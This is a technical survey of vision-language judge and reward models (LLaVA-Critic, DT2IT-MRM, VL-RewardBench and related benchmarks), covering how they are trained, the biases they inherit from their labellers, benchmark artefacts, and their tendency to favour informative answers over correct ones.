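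LLaVA-Critic's practical appeal to developers is its price. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o as the judge for the three rounds would have cost about $690, and the 7B chatbot did about equally well with LLaVA-Critic as with GPT-4o.

### LLaVA-Critic-R1 learns from the verdicts alone

*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reused the 40,000 pairs but discarded GPT-4o's reasons, so that the model would learn its own way of comparing answers instead of copying GPT-4o's. The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

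The model sees an image, a question and two answers. It writes out its reasoning first and then a verdict, which may be a tie. A program checks the verdict against the label and computes a reward:

r = 0.9 × r_pref + 0.1 × r_format

Here r_pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and r_format is 1 if the reasoning and verdict are in the required format. Neither term directly rewards the content of the reasoning. A correct attempt in the required format earns 1.0, and a wrong one in that format earns 0.1.

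The training method, GRPO, has the model judge each pair several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and all are properly formatted. The average reward is 0.775. The six right attempts score above it, so training makes them more likely, and it makes the two wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair.

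Reinforcement learning on the pairs alone worked better than imitating the verdicts and reasons in the full LLaVA-Critic data. Before this training, Qwen2.5-VL averaged 61.3% across two tests of vision-language judges, one of them VL-RewardBench. Imitation raised the average to 62.5% at best, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.1%. Imitation also made the model slightly worse at answering ordinary questions about images.

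### Why would judging practice improve answers?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 also became better at answering questions, although it was trained only to compare other models' answers. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.7% over 26 benchmarks. That gain is relative, since the average score rose 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. The average covers only 24 benchmarks, because the team left out two tests of computer use. It includes the two judging tests, but the gain on the other 22 is still about 3 points. With other starting models, the overall gain was smaller, between 1.2 and 1.7 points.

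One possible cause is that the model now reasons before it answers. To test this, the team trained a version of the model by rewarding it only for following the format.

| Type of test | Original model | Format reward only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general questions | 58.6 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Reasoning about images | 42.1 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Charts | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Reasoning about video | 46.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |

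The format accounts for almost half of the gain in the two reasoning categories and none of it in the other two, where it slightly lowered scores. The rest must come from the preference labels. Wang and colleagues think that deciding which of two answers fits the picture teaches the model to look more carefully. That's plausible, but a run with the images removed or the labels shuffled would test it more directly.

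Training a model to answer questions doesn't improve its judging the way critic training does. ThinkLite-VL, an earlier model, started from the same Qwen model and was trained on questions with known answers. It averaged 57.2% on the two judging tests, 4 points below the Qwen model. Critic training afterwards raised its average to 64.9%.

LLaVA-Critic-R1 can both answer questions and judge answers, so it can also choose among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had it write 128 answers per question and pick one through a knockout tournament. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 54.9% with a single answer to 64.0%, compared with 58.3% for taking the most common answer. At least one of the 128 answers was right for 94% of the questions, so the model still missed many correct answers. The gap between 64.0% and 94% overstates this problem, because 128 attempts at a multiple-choice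 question will usually include the right option by luck.

### What a critic inherits from its labeller

GPT-4V was a reasonable choice of labeller for VLFeedback. On 200 pairs, it agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But even with this average level of agreement, GPT-4V could consistently favour certain kinds of answer, and a critic trained on thousands of its labels can learn the same preference.

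GPT-4V may favour its own answers. It was one of the 12 models whose answers it rated, and it gave its own an average of 4.70 out of 5, while the next-best model got 3.95. Some of that lead was surely deserved, since the others were small open models. Li and colleagues also warn that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate answers. Its ratings for helpfulness and for faithfulness to the image have very similar distributions, so it may overrate the accuracy of answers that seem helpful.

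The labels reflect more than a preference for long answers or for GPT-4V's own. Li and colleagues trained a chatbot on pairs in which the longest answer always won, and another on pairs in which GPT-4V's answer always won. The first did worse overall than the chatbot had before this training, and the second didn't improve consistently. Training on GPT-4V's actual ratings improved the chatbot on every benchmark.

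Experiments with text judges show how a judge can pick up the bias of the model that labelled its training data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a Mistral 7B judge on verdicts and reasons from GPT-4. Its accuracy on a standard test with human labels rose from 57.1% to 70.0%. But accuracy fell from 32.2% to 18.2% on a set of pairs built so that GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, for instance by following misleading instructions. The same judge trained with GPT-3.5 as its teacher scored 26.9% on that set. Training on GPT-4's judgements therefore made the judge more accurate in general but much more likely to prefer GPT-4's answers when they were worse.

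Liu and colleagues also tested whether this bias comes from the verdicts or the reasons. They kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict, so that only the reasons differed. The judge trained on GPT-4's reasons still did worse on the trick pairs, but the gap shrank from almost 9 points to 5. If that carries over to images, LLaVA-Critic could pick up the bias from both the verdicts and the reasons. LLaVA-Critic-R1 isn't trained on the reasons, but it could still pick up the bias from GPT-4V's verdicts, which it learns from on most of its pairs.

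How much bias LLaVA-Critic could inherit depends on the model that labelled its training data. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that many vision-language judges favour their own answers, but that GPT-4o does so relatively little. This is mildly reassuring about the 72,782 single scores, which came from GPT-4o, but not about the 25,000 pairs from the older GPT-4V. The study also found favouritism within model families. LLaVA-1.5 13B tended to favour its successors, including LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the base model of the small LLaVA-Critic. A critic may therefore inherit preferences from its base model as well as from its labeller.

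Such preferences are hard to spot if the model that labelled the data, or a closely related one, also grades the final result. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data the judges had generated, especially on subjective questions. The DPO results for LLaVA-Critic have a similar weakness, because GPT models both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final results.

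*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) offers an alternative that needs no outside labeller. A model generates answers of deliberately different quality, so the better one is known in advance. The model then judges the answers and trains on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning leads to the expected verdict. This raised the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter Llama judge on VL-RewardBench from 38% to 51%. The method avoids GPT-4V's preferences, but the judge can learn only about the kinds of mistake it can make on purpose.

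## How accurate are later open vision-language reward models?

The self-trained Llama judge's 51% on VL-RewardBench beats the scores of most open models tested in 2024. It would amount to guessing on most tests, but this one consists largely of pairs that small models got wrong. By April 2026 the best open reward model had reached 83.5%, according to *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.2%. Most of that lead comes from questions about hallucinations, and the two models are tied at 76.7% on reasoning.

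### A test built from small models' mistakes

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs of answers: 183 on general questions about images, 749 on hallucinations and 318 on reasoning. The general and hallucination pairs come from existing preference data, including VLFeedback and RLHF-V. To find hard ones, the team had four small vision-language models judge each pair three times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the pairs that all four models got wrong in most of their attempts.

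That left 3,785 pairs, which the researchers checked by hand. They kept 932 and discarded the rest for reasons such as a wrong label or answers that differed only in style, so most of the pairs the models appeared to get wrong were not fair test items.

The team built the reasoning pairs differently, without using a small model to filter them. Three commercial models answered questions from two existing benchmarks, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, and the team paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%. GPT-4o drafted the labels and people checked them.

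The filter explains why some judges score far below 50%. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and a test keeps only the 20 it got wrong. If its verdicts don't change, it will score 0% on that test. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filter models, and it scored 19.1% on hallucinations but 51.1% on the unfiltered reasoning pairs. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a close relative of another filter model, scored 20.1% on hallucinations, 57.1% on reasoning, and 29.6% overall. On pairs drawn at random from the same kinds of task, Google's Gemini models scored above 95%. A VL-RewardBench score is therefore useful for comparing judges, but it doesn't estimate how often a judge errs on ordinary answers.

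Taking the majority of several verdicts can lower the score of a judge that is usually wrong. Li and colleagues asked each judge for five verdicts per pair and used the majority verdict. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, the majority of five is right only about 32% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B's score fell 1.7 points when they went from one verdict to five, whereas GPT-4o's rose 2.4 points when they went from one to seven.

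### Overall accuracy and the macro-average

Papers report VL-RewardBench results in two ways. If g, h and r are a judge's accuracy on general, hallucination and reasoning pairs, then

overall accuracy = (183g + 749h + 318r) / 1250

macro-average = (g + h + r) / 3

The hallucination group counts for 60% of overall accuracy but only a third of the macro-average. GPT-4o and the open scalar model IXC-2.5-Reward both have an overall accuracy of 65.8%. GPT-4o's macro-average is 62.4% and IXC-2.5-Reward's is 70.0%, because IXC-2.5-Reward scored 84.7% on the small general group and GPT-4o only 49.1%. Comparing one model's macro-average with another's overall accuracy can therefore make one look more accurate when it isn't.

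### Do judges fail at seeing or at reasoning?

Li and colleagues also labelled the type of error in 895 of the filtered pairs. In 531 of them, the worse answer was wrong about whether an object was in the picture. Judges got more than 67% of the pairs about existence or recognition wrong, compared with 41.8% of the reasoning pairs. The team concluded that perception limits judges more than reasoning does.

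The filter makes this comparison unfair, since only the perception pairs were limited to ones that four models had judged incorrectly. GPT-4o, which wasn't one of the four, had a much smaller gap, with errors on 32.4% of hallucination pairs and 29.5% of reasoning pairs. Its reasoning score may be inflated, since it wrote some of those answers and drafted the labels. Newer reward models make more errors on reasoning pairs than on hallucination pairs. DT2IT-MRM, the model with 83.5% overall, gets 8.7% of hallucination pairs and 23.3% of reasoning pairs wrong.

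The benchmark also provided an independent test of LLaVA-Critic, which was trained on GPT-labelled judgements. LLaVA-Critic scored 52.9% when it rated answers one at a time, 14.7 points above its base model, and 47.4% when it compared answers directly, 9.2 points above the base model. Both scores cover only the pairs for which the software could read the critic's scores. Direct comparison may have done worse partly because the benchmark's filter selected pairs that fool models making direct comparisons.

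### Multimodal RewardBench and its successor

Multimodal RewardBench, from 2025, is broader and covers correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. It has 5,211 pairs, but the public version omits the ones on toxicity, leaving 4,711. GPT-4o scores about 71% on the benchmark, GPT-5.2 75.3% and DT2IT-MRM 79.3%.

Gemini 3 Pro, a newer commercial model, does much better. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report a score of 91.1% for it in *MSRL*, though they average four groups of questions instead of counting every pair equally. On that basis, GPT-4o scores 74.9%, and the published scores for the open model DT2IT-MRM work out to about 82.8%, roughly halfway between the two. One of DT2IT-MRM's weak spots is code, where it scores 52.6%, close to guessing. The DT2IT-MRM team attributes this to a lack of code in the training pairs.

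Multimodal RewardBench 2, also from 2025, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, writing answers that mix text and pictures, and reasoning. Most of the benchmark requires the judge to assess images made by a model, which none of the other tests here require. GPT-4o averages 59.7%. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 64.6% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model prompted as a judge.

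Li, Fan and colleagues also built a reward model with unusually few resources, and it averages 59.9% on the same test. They froze Qwen3-VL-32B and trained only a small linear head on the hidden states of an intermediate layer. Each training pair contained a real caption and a damaged copy, for example with a red fence changed to a blue one. Nobody had to label the pairs, because the real caption is always the better one.

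### Scalar models against reasoning models

The open reward models of 2025 and 2026 follow two main designs. IXC-2.5-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward, BaseReward and DT2IT-MRM are scalar. R1-Reward and MSRL are generative and reason before giving a verdict. Like LLaVA-Critic-R1, they were trained with reinforcement learning.

Scores from different papers can't be used to tell which design is better, because the models' training data also differ. BaseReward therefore compares several designs trained on the same set of about 200,000 pairs. The table includes a scalar model, a generative one that outputs only "1" or "2", and one that was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o and reasons before it answers.

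| Test and area | Scalar | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench: correctness | 65.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| – preference | 62.1 | 64.7 | 64.3 |
| – knowledge | 69.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| – mathematics | 78.5 | 76.1 | 74.9 |
| – coding | 49.3 | 55.5 | 57.4 |
| – safety | 42.9 | 75.3 | 95.7 |
| – visual question answering | 84.3 | 83.9 | 83.8 |
| VL-RewardBench: general | 79.8 | 77.1 | 60.0 |
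| – hallucination | 78.4 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| – reasoning | 68.6 | 65.1 | 59.9 |

The scalar model scored highest in every group of VL-RewardBench and in the knowledge and mathematics areas of Multimodal RewardBench. The reasoning model scored highest on code and, by a very large margin, on safety. The three designs average 68.1%, 68.3% and 68.6% over the six areas of Multimodal RewardBench other than safety, so they are almost equally accurate there.

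The safety result is weak evidence for choosing one design over another. Li, Fan and colleagues found that their own models' scores on this part of the test depended largely on answer length. Their 2B version tended to prefer shorter answers and scored 99.8%, while their 8B version, trained on the same kind of caption pairs, tended to prefer longer ones and scored 18.7%. The scalar model's 42.9% could have a similar cause. The BaseReward team instead argues that the generative models draw on safety knowledge already in the underlying model, and that a scalar model could catch up with suitable training pairs.

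MSRL reports a similar comparison on two sizes of another model, InternVL3.5, in which neither version was consistently better. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar version's macro-average was 0.7 points higher at 4B and 2.3 points lower at 8B. On safety, the scalar version scored higher at both sizes, the opposite of what BaseReward found.

BaseReward also lists R1-Reward, after reinforcement learning, at 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, which would be the best result for any open model. The DT2IT-MRM team disputes that figure because, they say, the original evaluation always put the chosen answer first, which would inflate the score of a judge that favours the first position. When they randomised the order, R1-Reward scored 53.0%, and on VL-RewardBench it fell from a published 71.9% to 50.8%. Some of the drop may be unrelated to judgement, because R1-Reward often got stuck repeating itself and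 never gave a readable verdict. Other reasoning judges do better. MR. Judge, another 7B model, has a published score of 75.5% on VL-RewardBench, slightly above Skywork-VL Reward's 73.1%.

The scalar design's advantage is clearer in computation than in accuracy. The BaseReward paper reports using each kind of judge to train a 3B chatbot that wrote eight answers to each prompt. BaseReward, a scalar model, scored each answer once. R1-Reward compares two answers at a time, and it wrote out its reasoning for all 56 ordered pairs. Training with BaseReward gave better results on seven of nine measures, although R1-Reward was marginally ahead on mathematics. The best chatbot came from a mixed reward, which gave full marks if the answer matched a known solution and used BaseReward's score otherwise. The mixed reward raised accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, from 61.8% to 64.3%,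 whereas BaseReward alone lowered it to 60.9%.

### Taking both answers from one model

DT2IT-MRM is a scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, and most of the work on it went into the training pairs. The DT2IT-MRM paper argues that earlier data sets let a reward model learn which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is right. If a strong model wrote most of the chosen answers and a weak one most of the rejected ones, the strong model's phrasing predicts the label. In some subsets of IXC-2.5-Reward's data, one model wrote all the rejected answers.

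Their pipeline for single images has five steps:

1. Collect questions about images that come with a reference answer.
2. Pick one of six models at random for each question and have it write several different answers. The chosen and the rejected answer then normally share a style.
3. Have GPT-5.2 score all the answers together on six criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, with the reference answer in front of it.
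4. If all the answers are bad, have a commercial model write a better one with the help of the reference. If all are good, add noise to the image and have the original model answer again, so that it makes mistakes in its usual style.
5. Have GPT-5.2 score each answer again on its own. Keep a pair only if both rounds of scoring agree on which answer is better.

Scoring answers in a list introduces position bias, so the second round scores each answer separately and removes pairs whose order changes. For example, if GPT-5.2 gives answer A an 8 and answer B a 6 when it scores them together, but gives A a 6 and B a 7 when it scores them separately, the pair is dropped. This check cut the data from 405,000 pairs to 337,000 but still raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 75.6% to 77.7%.

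The fourth step partly undoes the second, because when a commercial model writes the better answer, the two answers again come from different models. The team varies the commercial model, so there is no single style to recognise, but a reward model could still learn that polished commercial prose usually wins. The team also didn't test separately whether taking both answers from the same model helps, for example by repeating the pipeline with answers from different models. At equal size, its data set beat four existing ones on average over three benchmarks, but it also used a newer labeller and reference answers, either of which could explain the difference.

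Another 133,000 pairs come from human choices between two generated images. The reward model receives both images and the text prompt, and the answers are statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". These pairs add training on multi-image inputs, and they raised VL-RewardBench accuracy by a further 1.4 points.

Finally, the team cleaned five public data sets. Existing reward models voted on each pair, and the team reversed the labels that the votes most strongly contradicted. The current version of DT2IT-MRM then checked the labels. Where it disagreed with a label, several vision-language models judged the pair in both orders, and the majority decided the label. The team retrained the model on the result and repeated the process with more data. Adding the five sets without cleaning lowered VL-RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 77.9%, while adding them with cleaning raised it to 83.5%.

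### VL-RewardBench scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Judge | Type | Overall | Macro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | prompted | 29.6 | 36.5 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | prompted | 65.8 | 62.4 |
| 2025 | IXC-2.5-Reward 7B | scalar | 65.8 | 70.0 |
| 2025 | Skywork-VL Reward 7B | scalar | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| May 2025 | R1-Reward 7B, as published | reasoning | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| September 2025 | BaseReward 7B, as published | scalar | 82.2 | 80.9 |
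| April 2026 | R1-Reward 7B, retested | reasoning | 50.8 | 46.6 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | prompted | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| April 2026 | DT2IT-MRM 8B | scalar | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| October 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B, frozen, with linear head | scalar | 72.4 | 64.9 |

The DT2IT-MRM team points out that BaseReward's published figures are inconsistent. Its scores for the three groups are 68.6%, 92.2% and 81.8%, which give an overall accuracy of about 86% when weighted by the number of pairs, not the published 82.2%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, and outsiders can't check which because the model isn't public. The same problem affects the 84.4% published for a pair of BaseReward models working together, the only figure in these studies higher than DT2IT-MRM's. DT2IT-MRM's own scores are consistent with each other.

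MSRL is missing from the table because its only published overall score is a macro-average, 75.9%. Weighting its three group scores gives about 77% overall. Gemini 3 Pro scores about the same overall, with a macro-average of 73.4%. By macro-average, DT2IT-MRM is only about a point ahead of MSRL. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, MSRL reaches 77.5% and is slightly ahead.

### Training on the test's own sources

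Some of the progress on VL-RewardBench may come from training on the collections that supplied its questions. One of these is RLAIF-V, a public set of pairs about hallucinations. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's pairs, about a quarter, overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. Models they trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60 to 64% for models not trained on those pairs. The RLAIF-V models had no advantage on the remaining pairs.

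DT2IT-MRM's training data excluded overlapping samples, so memorised pairs shouldn't explain its score. But four of its five public training sets (RLAIF-V, POVID, VLFeedback and WildVision) were also sources for VL-RewardBench. Even without shared pairs, the model trained on mistakes produced in the same way as those in the test. Adding cleaned versions of the first three sets raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 82.1%, while Multimodal RewardBench accuracy stayed at about 79%. The uncleaned sets lowered the VL-RewardBench score, so using familiar sources isn't enough by itself to raise it. Still, the last four points on VL-RewardBench are weak evidence that DT2IT-MRM became a better judge in general.

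### Does a higher score make a more useful judge?

VL-RewardBench reports that a judge's accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts how useful it is in practice. Six judges each picked the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, and the resulting improvement correlated with their benchmark accuracy at above 0.9. When GPT-4o chose, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. However, MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's reasoning pairs, and the judges ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

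Among reward models of similar quality, a higher VL-RewardBench score doesn't reliably mean better answer selection. Li, Fan and colleagues had their reward models choose from 16 answers to each of a set of hard questions that a chatbot often got wrong. The 2B model picked the right answer 3.6 percentage points more often than the 8B model, although the 8B model scores slightly higher on VL-RewardBench (68.2% against 66.9%). They then retrained a reward model on the chatbots' own answers, which automatic checks had labelled good or bad. The share of captions containing an invented object was 5.1 percentage points lower among those it picked than among the chatbots' default captions, but its VL-RewardBench accuracy fell to 61.5%. The check that labelled the captions also measured the improvement, so the captions may not be better in other ways.

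The results in *DT2IT-MRM* are mixed as well. Skywork-VL Reward was 7 points more accurate overall than IXC-2.5-Reward and better at picking the best of four answers from LLaVA-OneVision. But when the two models labelled pairs for DPO training, IXC-2.5-Reward's labels produced the better chatbot on all three tests. DT2IT-MRM beat both models in each case, so a 10-point lead on the benchmark does seem to predict better results in use, though a lead of one or two points is little evidence of them.

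### What text-only preferences add

Preference pairs with images are scarce and expensive, but text-only pairs are plentiful. BaseReward trained the same vision-language model on one data set at a time and found that some text-only sets produced reward models as good as those trained on image sets, at least on Multimodal RewardBench.

| Training data | Pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | – preference | – knowledge | – visual questions | VL-RewardBench hallucination |
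|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (images) | 83,000 | 65.3 | 49.2 | 61.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| MMPR (images) | 2 million | 69.8 | 49.8 | 59.2 | 84.0 | 95.5 |
| Tülu 3 (text) | 65,000 | 70.1 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 |
| Olmo 2 (text) | 378,000 | 71.4 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 85.6 | 57.6 |

MMPR did better than both text sets on safety and mathematics, so those parts of the text data can't explain why text beat MMPR overall, although the team credits them. The text sets did better on knowledge and general preference, where the model scored near chance after training on either image set. On hallucinations, the image sets were more than 30 points ahead.

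MSRL relies on text much more heavily. Training started with 40,000 written judgements and continued with reinforcement learning on 400,000 text-only preferences, with the vision encoder frozen. The next stage used 20,000 examples in which a caption written by GPT-5 replaced each image or video. Before the last stage, the model was also trained to produce the same reasoning from an image as it had from the caption. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples with the actual images and videos.

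The 8B model's macro-average on VL-RewardBench was 66.6% when it was trained on image data alone and 75.9% after the full training programme. Without the text stage, it scored 68.8%. Without the final image stage, it scored 72.6%, so a model that had done no reinforcement learning on images was better at judging answers about images than one trained only on image preferences.

These results may mean that judging takes two skills, recognizing what is in the picture and comparing two answers, and that the second can be learned from text. The underlying models already recognize images fairly well. They need more training in comparing answers, checking each claim and not favoring an answer for its style, and text provides plenty of that. The 4B version of MSRL fits this interpretation, since it improved most on hallucinations (from 65.4% to 80.5%), where the image should matter most.

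Text training may instead teach a model which answers sound better, and the benchmarks may reward this. A judge that prefers careful, well-organised answers could gain several points without getting better at interpreting the image. The BaseReward results somewhat support this explanation, because text helped with general preference and knowledge and helped least with hallucinations. The results for the 8B version of MSRL also support it, because removing the text stage lowered the model's score by 12.7 points on general questions, but by less than 5 on hallucinations and on reasoning.

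Both could be true, and accuracy can't distinguish between them. The direct test would be to see how the text-trained judges perform when the image is missing or wrong, but neither team reports this.

### Better at ranking than at scoring

All the accuracies so far come from choosing between two answers. Some uses, such as discarding every answer below 3 out of 5, need a score that is meaningful without a comparison. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested such scores from three judges: LLaVA-Critic 7B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision 15B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 5,717 answers on 14 kinds of visual task, and each answer had been scored from 1 to 5 by one person.

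The judges matched the human score exactly only 32 to 34% of the time. The team used *conformal prediction* to measure how uncertain a single score is. This method measures how far a judge's scores were from human ones on half of the answers, then puts a range around each new score that should contain the human score 90% of the time. A range with a width of 4 would cover the whole scale. LLaVA-Critic's ranges had an average width of 3.05, so a score of 3 from it is compatible with nearly any human score.

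LLaVA-Critic's main problem was overrating bad answers. Its scores were on average 1.7 points too high for answers people rated 1, and 0.7 points too low for those they rated 5. Scores squeezed towards the middle can still rank answers correctly, but the scores themselves become unreliable. For example, a filter that discards answers scored below 3 would let through many that a person would rate 1.

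The contrast is clearest on questions about charts, where LLaVA-Critic's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, the highest of the 14 tasks, but its ranges were 3.08 wide. On WIT, a set of Wikipedia images, the correlation was only 0.16 and the ranges were narrower, at 2.38. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can rank answers correctly without being able to score them.

Saying that a judge "can rank" answers overstates what a correlation of 0.51 shows. The spread of the human scores may also explain part of the contrast. If answers about charts tend to be either right or badly wrong, the human scores will be widely spread, which makes a high correlation and a wide range more likely. A judge can also have a narrow range without being able to tell good answers from bad if nearly all answers on a task get a 3 or a 4.

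The quality of the human scores matters too. On Polaris, a set of image captions scored by several people, the same LLaVA-Critic had a correlation of 0.91 and ranges only 0.68 wide. Captioning is a simpler task, and averaging several people's scores removes much of the noise. LLaVA-Critic can evidently give meaningful scores in some settings, but developers need human scores from their own task to check whether it does so there.

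The study did not include scalar reward models such as DT2IT-MRM. A single score from such a model is even less informative on its own, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

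## Do vision-language judges need the image to reach a verdict?

To test whether judges use the image, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) removed it from the inputs of six judges in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. Accuracy fell by about 4 points at most, and on one benchmark two of the judges did slightly better without the image. The judges mostly picked the more detailed answer, whether or not it matched the picture. The small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that they ignored the image, because many individual verdicts can change without much effect on the total. The judges' poor performance when the more detailed answer is wrong is stronger evidence of a problem.

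### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou and colleagues define the *image reliance score* as a judge's pairwise accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it:

image reliance = accuracy(question, image, answers) − accuracy(question, answers)

A judge that gets 80 of 100 pairs right with the images and 55 without them scores 25 points. The team measured this on VL-RewardBench and on the 7,756 pairs of MLLM-as-a-Judge, which Xiong and colleagues kept out of LLaVA-Critic's training. All six judges are general-purpose models given a judging prompt, so the results don't cover trained reward models such as DT2IT-MRM.

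| Judge | Image reliance, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Image reliance, VL-RewardBench | Accuracy with image, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Accuracy with image, VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 | 66.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 | 66.9% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 2.82 | 4.02 | 65.3% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.89 | 2.13 | 56.2% | 44.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | −1.01 | 2.52 | 59.0% | 48.8% |
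| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | −0.13 | 1.88 | 65.4% | 56.0% |

Every score is under 3 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and under 5 on VL-RewardBench. A difference of 0.13 points is about ten verdicts out of 7,756, so the two negative scores don't show that images do harm.

### What informativeness bias measures

One of the study's examples shows a photo of a park and asks for the park's name. One answer correctly says that the photo doesn't show the name. The other gives an invented name and claims it is carved on a bench. The judge picked the second answer.

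Zou and colleagues call this *informativeness bias*. They define informativeness as how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To label the more informative answer in each pair, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers without the image. They told it to consider helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail, to ignore correctness, and not to declare a tie. Human annotators with the same instructions agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of a sample of 100 pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and on 94% of a sample from VL-RewardBench. Because conciseness also counts as informativeness in the prompt, the labels don't measure detail alone.

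The team then split each benchmark in two. In the *informativeness-driven* subset, people preferred the more informative answer. In the *correctness-driven* subset, they preferred the less informative one, so a judge that goes by detail will get these misleading pairs wrong. Informativeness bias is the difference in accuracy:

informativeness bias = accuracy(informativeness-driven) − accuracy(correctness-driven)

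A judge that made mistakes equally often in both subsets would have a bias of 0, and one that always picked the more informative answer would have a bias of 100 points. The name "correctness-driven" implies that people rejected the detailed answer because it was wrong, but sometimes they may have preferred a short answer.

### The arithmetic for GPT-4o

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, 32% of the pairs are misleading. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 66.45% and its bias is 59 points. If a is its accuracy on the informativeness-driven pairs and b its accuracy on the misleading ones, then

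0.68a + 0.32b = 66.45 and a − b = 59

Substituting b = a − 59 gives a = 66.45 + 0.32 × 59, or about 85.3%. That makes b about 26.3%, a little over half the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing on the misleading pairs.

With equal numbers of both kinds of pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be (85.3 + 26.3) / 2, or about 56%. When Zou and colleagues balanced the benchmark by dropping pairs at random, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

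By the same figures, GPT-4o picked the more informative answer about 82% of the time (0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 73.7%), compared with 68% for people. A program that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on this benchmark without seeing an image, slightly higher than any of the judges scored with its ordinary prompt.

The team argues that the balanced figure better reflects the judges' real performance. But a 50% share of misleading pairs is no more natural than 32%, and the share in practice depends on what the judge is comparing. In reinforcement learning it could rise over time, since a chatbot rewarded for detail may learn to add details it can't see in the image.

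A large bias can also come from poor perception of the image. A judge that can't make out the image has to guess, and on this benchmark the more informative answer is the better guess. Even a judge that tries to check every claim could therefore show a large gap between the subsets. Whether this explains the gap depends on what the judge can perceive in the images.

The labels add some uncertainty too. Zou and colleagues found many mistakes in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before testing. In one published example, the correction moved the preference from a long answer to a short one, which would turn an informativeness-driven pair into a misleading one. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed, so it's hard to tell how much the corrections affected the measured bias.

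### Right answer, wrong verdict

To see whether judges miss what is in the image or fail to use it, Zou and colleagues asked them the original questions directly. For the park photo, the model that had accepted the invented name answered that the image doesn't reveal the name.

In another case, the question was what is written at the top of the left page of an open book. The correct answer gave only the heading. The wrong answer described both pages at length but mistook a photo caption for the heading. GPT-4o picked the long answer and stated that the heading was on the right-hand page. When it answered the question itself, it gave the correct heading and placed it on the left.

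The team shows several such cases but doesn't count them. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) do count them in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took correct answers from the same benchmark and made a copy of each with a false visual detail, such as a different colour or number of objects, while keeping the reasoning plausible. Each judge compared the two versions and separately answered the visual question.

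| Judge | Picked the correct version | Wrong verdict, wrong own answer | Wrong verdict, right own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

More than half of the wrong verdicts came from judges that had answered the question correctly. Better visual perception alone wouldn't fix those errors. The count may be somewhat too high, because a model can guess the right answer or sometimes reach it without seeing the detail that the researchers changed.

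Park and colleagues also made versions with both faulty reasoning and a false visual detail. Both judges rejected these more than 80% of the time. Their accuracy was over 10 points lower when only the visual detail was wrong, so some of their apparent skill at spotting bad answers came from detecting faulty reasoning.

### Is the bias just a preference for length?

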